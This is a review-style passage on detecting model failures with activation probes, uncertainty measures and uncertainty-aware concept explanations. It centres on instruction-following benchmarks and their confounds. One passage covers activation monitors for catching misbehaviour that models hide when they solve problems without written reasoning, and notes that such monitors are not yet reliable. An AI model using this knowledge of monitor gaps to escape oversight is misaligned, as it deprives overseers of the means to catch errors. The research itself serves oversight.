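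Such signals can also carry over to new material. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on trivia questions, and the probes also predicted whether a model would answer correctly on other knowledge datasets, in models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Knowing facts may be more uniform than following instructions, since avoiding a word and counting sentences take different skills. Lugoloobi and colleagues note that the trivia probes were substantially weaker on mathematical reasoning.

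More reasoning made success harder for the linear probe to predict. When GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, went from low to high reasoning effort, its success rate on maths rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A non-linear probe still reached 0.76 at high effort, so the activations seem to have kept some information that the linear probe couldn't extract.

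### How developers use activations now

Developers have a growing practical reason to read activations. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey writes that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the output and the written reasoning may miss misbehaviour. He says Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems this way. This is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how neural networks work and now favours research likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months.

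The team is working on monitors that inspect activations directly. Anthropic already runs monitors in production that are built on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey reports that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Such monitors look for more serious problems than a forbidden word in a resume, and for some kinds of problem nobody will have labelled examples. A monitor built on a linear probe would then have to detect kinds of problem it was not trained on, and Heo and colleagues' probe failed to generalise to a new type of instruction.

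## How well uncertainty estimates reveal errors

Besides examining a model's activations for signs that a response has failed, a user could ask the model how confident it is or check how much probability it gave to the words it wrote. In the second Apple paper, Heo and colleagues compared such signals on instruction-following, whereas earlier research on uncertainty had mostly dealt with facts.

A response can be true and still break an instruction, so a method that works for checking facts may not work for checking whether a model followed instructions. Semantic entropy, a leading method for factual questions, generates several answers and treats differences in meaning as a sign of uncertainty. In the paper's example, a model given a prompt about exercise might write "Regular exercise strengthens muscles" one time and "Regular exercise reduces stress" the next. Semantic entropy would be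 high because the sentences differ in meaning, even though both follow the instruction.

### The measures

Heo and colleagues tested six existing measures. Verbalized confidence is a score from 0 to 9 that the model gives when asked. P(true) is the probability the model gives to "A" when it is shown a response and asked to choose between "(A) Follow instructions" and "(B) Not follow instructions". Normalized p(true), p(A)/(p(A) + p(B)), ignores any probability assigned to other tokens. If "A" gets 0.3 and "B" gets 0.1, p(true) is 0.3 and normalized p(true) is 0.75.

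The other measures use the probabilities the model gives to the response's tokens. Sequence probability multiplies them, while perplexity averages them in a way that removes the direct effect of length. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a three-token response has a sequence probability of 0.125 and a ten-token response about 0.001, but both have a perplexity of 2. Mean token entropy is meant to capture how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens.

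The researchers also trained a linear probe on 70% of the data and tested it on the rest. They calculated its AUROC within each instruction type and averaged the results, so this probe could not score well just by recognising the type.

### What distorts the scores on IFEval

Heo and colleagues tested only the six existing measures on IFEval's own prompts, and almost every average AUROC was between 0.43 and 0.57, close to guessing. The exception was sequence probability for LLaMA-2-chat-13B, at 0.61, which the researchers suspect benefited from differences in length. Failed responses tended to be longer (298 tokens on average for LLaMA-2-chat-7B, against 241 for successful ones), and longer responses usually have a lower sequence probability. But length doesn't reliably indicate failure, since Mistral's successful responses were the longer ones when it had to follow instructions about keywords.

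The quality of the writing also affected verbalized confidence. LLaMA-2-chat-7B gave an average score of 7.4 to good responses that broke the instruction and 7.0 to poor ones that followed it. The paper presents this as uncertainty about the task mixing with uncertainty about the instruction. But the prompt asked the model to rate a chatbot's output for "overall performance" and never mentioned confidence, so a model that gave a vague answer a lower score was doing what the prompt asked.

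Models also differ in how obvious their failures are. When GPT-4 graded how well responses followed their instructions, LLaMA-2-chat-13B's successes scored 1.11 points higher than its failures on a ten-point scale. For the 7B model, the gap was only 0.54, so its failures were probably harder to spot.

### A benchmark with subtle errors

To control for these factors, Heo and colleagues built a benchmark in which every model assesses the same responses. GPT-4 screened out poor writing. It also wrote the responses in the "controlled" part, keeping correct and incorrect ones to similar lengths.

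One prompt is to write a short resume for a refinery operator with five years of experience, including the keywords "friends" and "Hanson". The correct response describes working with friends at Hanson Chemicals. The subtly wrong one uses "colleagues" instead of "friends", and the clearly wrong one omits both keywords. The clearly wrong resume also gives the operator ten years of experience, so a model could rate it lower without checking the keywords.

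The "realistic" part contains responses that the four tested models and LLaMA-2-chat-70B wrote, with their natural differences in length. The table shows the range of average AUROCs across the four models.

| Measure | Clear errors | Subtle errors | Realistic responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 0.64–0.71 | 0.52–0.56 | 0.48–0.53 |
| p(true) | 0.45–0.56 | 0.44–0.48 | 0.47–0.51 |
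| Normalized p(true) | 0.54–0.72 | 0.51–0.62 | 0.51–0.56 |
| Perplexity | 0.58–0.62 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.42–0.52 |
| Sequence probability | 0.42–0.48 | 0.47–0.52 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.43–0.57 | 0.46–0.57 | 0.46–0.51 |
| Probe | 0.72–0.79 | 0.51–0.58 | 0.61–0.72 |

The probe did best on clear errors for all four models. But perplexity beat it on subtle errors for both LLaMA models, and so did normalized p(true) for Phi-3, scoring 0.62 to the probe's 0.53. None of these measures would be much help to a user who needed to catch a single missing keyword.

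On realistic responses, sequence probability scored 0.62 for LLaMA-2-chat-7B and the probe scored 0.61. The probe scored higher for the other three models, but that lead is fragile because the average weights each type of instruction equally, however few responses it has. Instructions about which language to write in have only 12 responses, of which about four would have been in the test set, and the probe scored 1.00 on them for three models. Across the other seven types, the probe averages 0.59 to 0.68, and sequence probability scores higher for three of the four models.

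The probe scores in the table come from each model's middle layer, but for LLaMA-2-chat-13B an early layer scored higher on both subtle errors (0.62) and realistic responses (0.68).

### Whether models know more than they express

Heo and colleagues interpret the probe's advantage as a gap between what a model's internal states "know" and what the model can express. This may be right, but the comparison favours the probe. The probe learned what counts as a failure from hundreds of labelled examples, while the model saw none before giving its score. The prompt for that score asked about overall quality rather than about the instruction. The prompt for normalized p(true) did ask about the instruction, and that measure still trailed the probe on clear errors, so the wording of the prompt can't explain the whole gap.

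How GPT-4 produced the failures may also have helped the probe. GPT-4 wrote each wrong response from a prompt that included a correct one and an order to disregard the instruction. If this left traces in the style, a probe could learn to detect those traces instead of whether the response followed the instruction.

The benchmark also provides little evidence about whether a model can recognise its own failures. None of the four models wrote the controlled responses, and each wrote less than a quarter of the realistic ones. The experiment therefore mostly measures how well a model judges text it did not write.

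Newer models can still be poor at judging whether a response meets a requirement. *LIFT* (2026) compares models' judgments with human labels on 305 pairs of a requirement and a response. Humans rejected 78 of the responses. When Gemma-4-31B saw the whole prompt and response, it accepted 292, including at least 65 that humans had rejected. Judgments improved when the model saw only the relevant part of the text and the single requirement that applied to it. The bias towards acceptance isn't universal. In *SEQUOR* (2026), all four models tested as judges were better at detecting violations than at confirming that a response complied.

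### Stated confidence in newer models

Dong and colleagues tested more directly how well a model can predict its own success. They asked Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B how confident each was that it would follow a prompt, before it answered. The stated scores had AUROCs of 0.55 and 0.52, while a linear probe reached 0.76 for both models. Two of the objections to the Apple comparison don't apply here, because each model was asked about its confidence and judged on its own response.

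The probe still had an advantage from its 400 labelled prompts. It might have learned which types of instruction the model usually fails to follow, and rewordings of the same original prompt could have appeared in both its training and test data. Dong and colleagues also report results for the best-performing layer. Even so, they describe the probes as far from reliable.

Heo's interpretation has stronger support outside instruction-following. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies two nearly perpendicular directions in a model's activations, one that tracks whether an answer is accurate and another that tracks the model's stated confidence. Steering the stated confidence to match the internal accuracy signal made it four to seven times better calibrated, meaning closer to the model's actual success rate.

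Other results suggest that a model's stated confidence depends heavily on how it is asked. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested five Qwen2.5 models and found that slightly different prompts produced confidence scores that barely correlated. A low AUROC from a single prompt, like the one in the Apple paper, is therefore weak evidence about what a model could express with a different prompt.

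The best measure also varies by task. Heo and colleagues call normalized p(true) reliable on clear errors and realistic responses, although it scored at most 0.56 on realistic responses. On questions about tables, *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.51 for p(true) with a Gemini model, no better than guessing, but 0.81 for the same model's verbalized confidence.

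Errors are even harder to detect in long answers. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. Their tasks, such as multiplying matrices, have a single correct answer that a program can check piece by piece. Measures based on token probabilities beat verbalized confidence. The sum of the tokens' log probabilities, which orders answers the same way as sequence probability, was the best measure for ranking.

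Amit and colleagues also compared models with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised the share of correct items by 78.2% in relative terms but lowered AUROC by 23.3%, meaning the models' confidence was worse at picking out the errors that remained. Many models struggled to distinguish right from wrong items within a single answer, with AUROCs of 0.45 to 0.7. Someone checking a long calculation would need that distinction to know which number to recheck.

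A record of a model's past results can help estimate whether it will succeed at a new task. In *Confidence Comes from Experience*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) store each task a model attempts, its stated confidence and whether it succeeded. For a new task, their method finds 50 earlier attempts at similar tasks with similar stated confidence and calculates the share that succeeded. If the stated confidence was 90% each time but only 30 of the 50 attempts succeeded, the estimate is 60%. The method then shows the model the retrieved records, asks it to restate its confidence, and averages that number with the estimate.

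Zhang and colleagues tested this method on four models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In 23 of 24 comparisons, its AUROC was at least as high as that from comparing ten sampled answers. On tasks where the models act as agents, withholding the 10% of results with the lowest confidence raised the success rate of the rest by up to 8.7 percentage points. The method doesn't use activations, so labelled outcomes can improve a confidence estimate without a probe.

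Developers don't need uncertainty estimates for an instruction such as "use no commas", because they can run a program that checks it. The estimates are useful for instructions that no program can check, such as Heo and colleagues' example of telling a counselling chatbot to avoid potentially traumatic topics. Neither part of their benchmark tests instructions of this kind.

### Uncertainty in concept explanations

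Explanations of a model can be uncertain too. A concept explanation uses human concepts rather than pixels to describe what a model relies on, such as "grass" and "horse" for a pasture. *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware* (Piratla, Heo and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to estimate how far to trust the importance given to each concept.

To produce such an explanation, the method first scores how strongly each concept is present in each image of a collection, according to the classifier's activations. It then finds the weights that best predict the classifier's score for a class from those concept scores. A large weight means the concept is important. Piratla and colleagues use CLIP to recognise concepts from their names, so people don't have to label them.

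The concept scores are noisy when a concept is hard to see or when the classifier's activations contain little information about it. The second step has little data on concepts that rarely appear in the images. If the list of concepts is long, an irrelevant one can then get a large weight by chance.

Piratla and colleagues therefore give every concept score an error range:

score = cos θ × cos α, error = sin θ × sin α

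Here cos θ measures how well CLIP matches the image to the concept's name, and cos α measures how well the classifier's activations can reproduce CLIP's scores for that concept. Suppose cos θ is 0.8. If the classifier encodes the concept perfectly, cos α is 1 and the score is 0.8 with no error. If cos α is 0.6, the score and the error are both 0.48.

The second step is Bayesian, meaning it starts with an assumption and revises it using the data. The assumption is that each weight is probably near zero, and it is stronger for concepts with larger errors, so a noisy concept needs more evidence to count as important. This step produces an average and a spread for each weight, and the researchers rank concepts by the average divided by the spread.

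In one experiment, Piratla and colleagues explained the same scene classifier with two collections of photographs. Their method's importance scores, which depended on a concept's rank and ran from 0 to 1, differed by 0.19 on average between the collections, compared with 0.32 to 0.41 for three earlier methods. Pulling uncertain weights towards zero could produce such agreement without making the explanations more accurate, so they also compared each method with an explanation based on human labels of the concepts. Their method came closest, but the human-labelled explanation changed by 0.41 between the collections, which makes it an unreliable standard.

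Another test used 40 object categories for which people had already identified an irrelevant cue, such as a door in pictures of doormats. The new method ranked the cue among the top 50 of 2,020 concepts for 36 of the categories, compared with 31 and 29 for two earlier methods. Piratla and colleagues did not measure how many of the other highly ranked concepts were wrong, and their error ranges don't account for how well CLIP itself has learned a concept.
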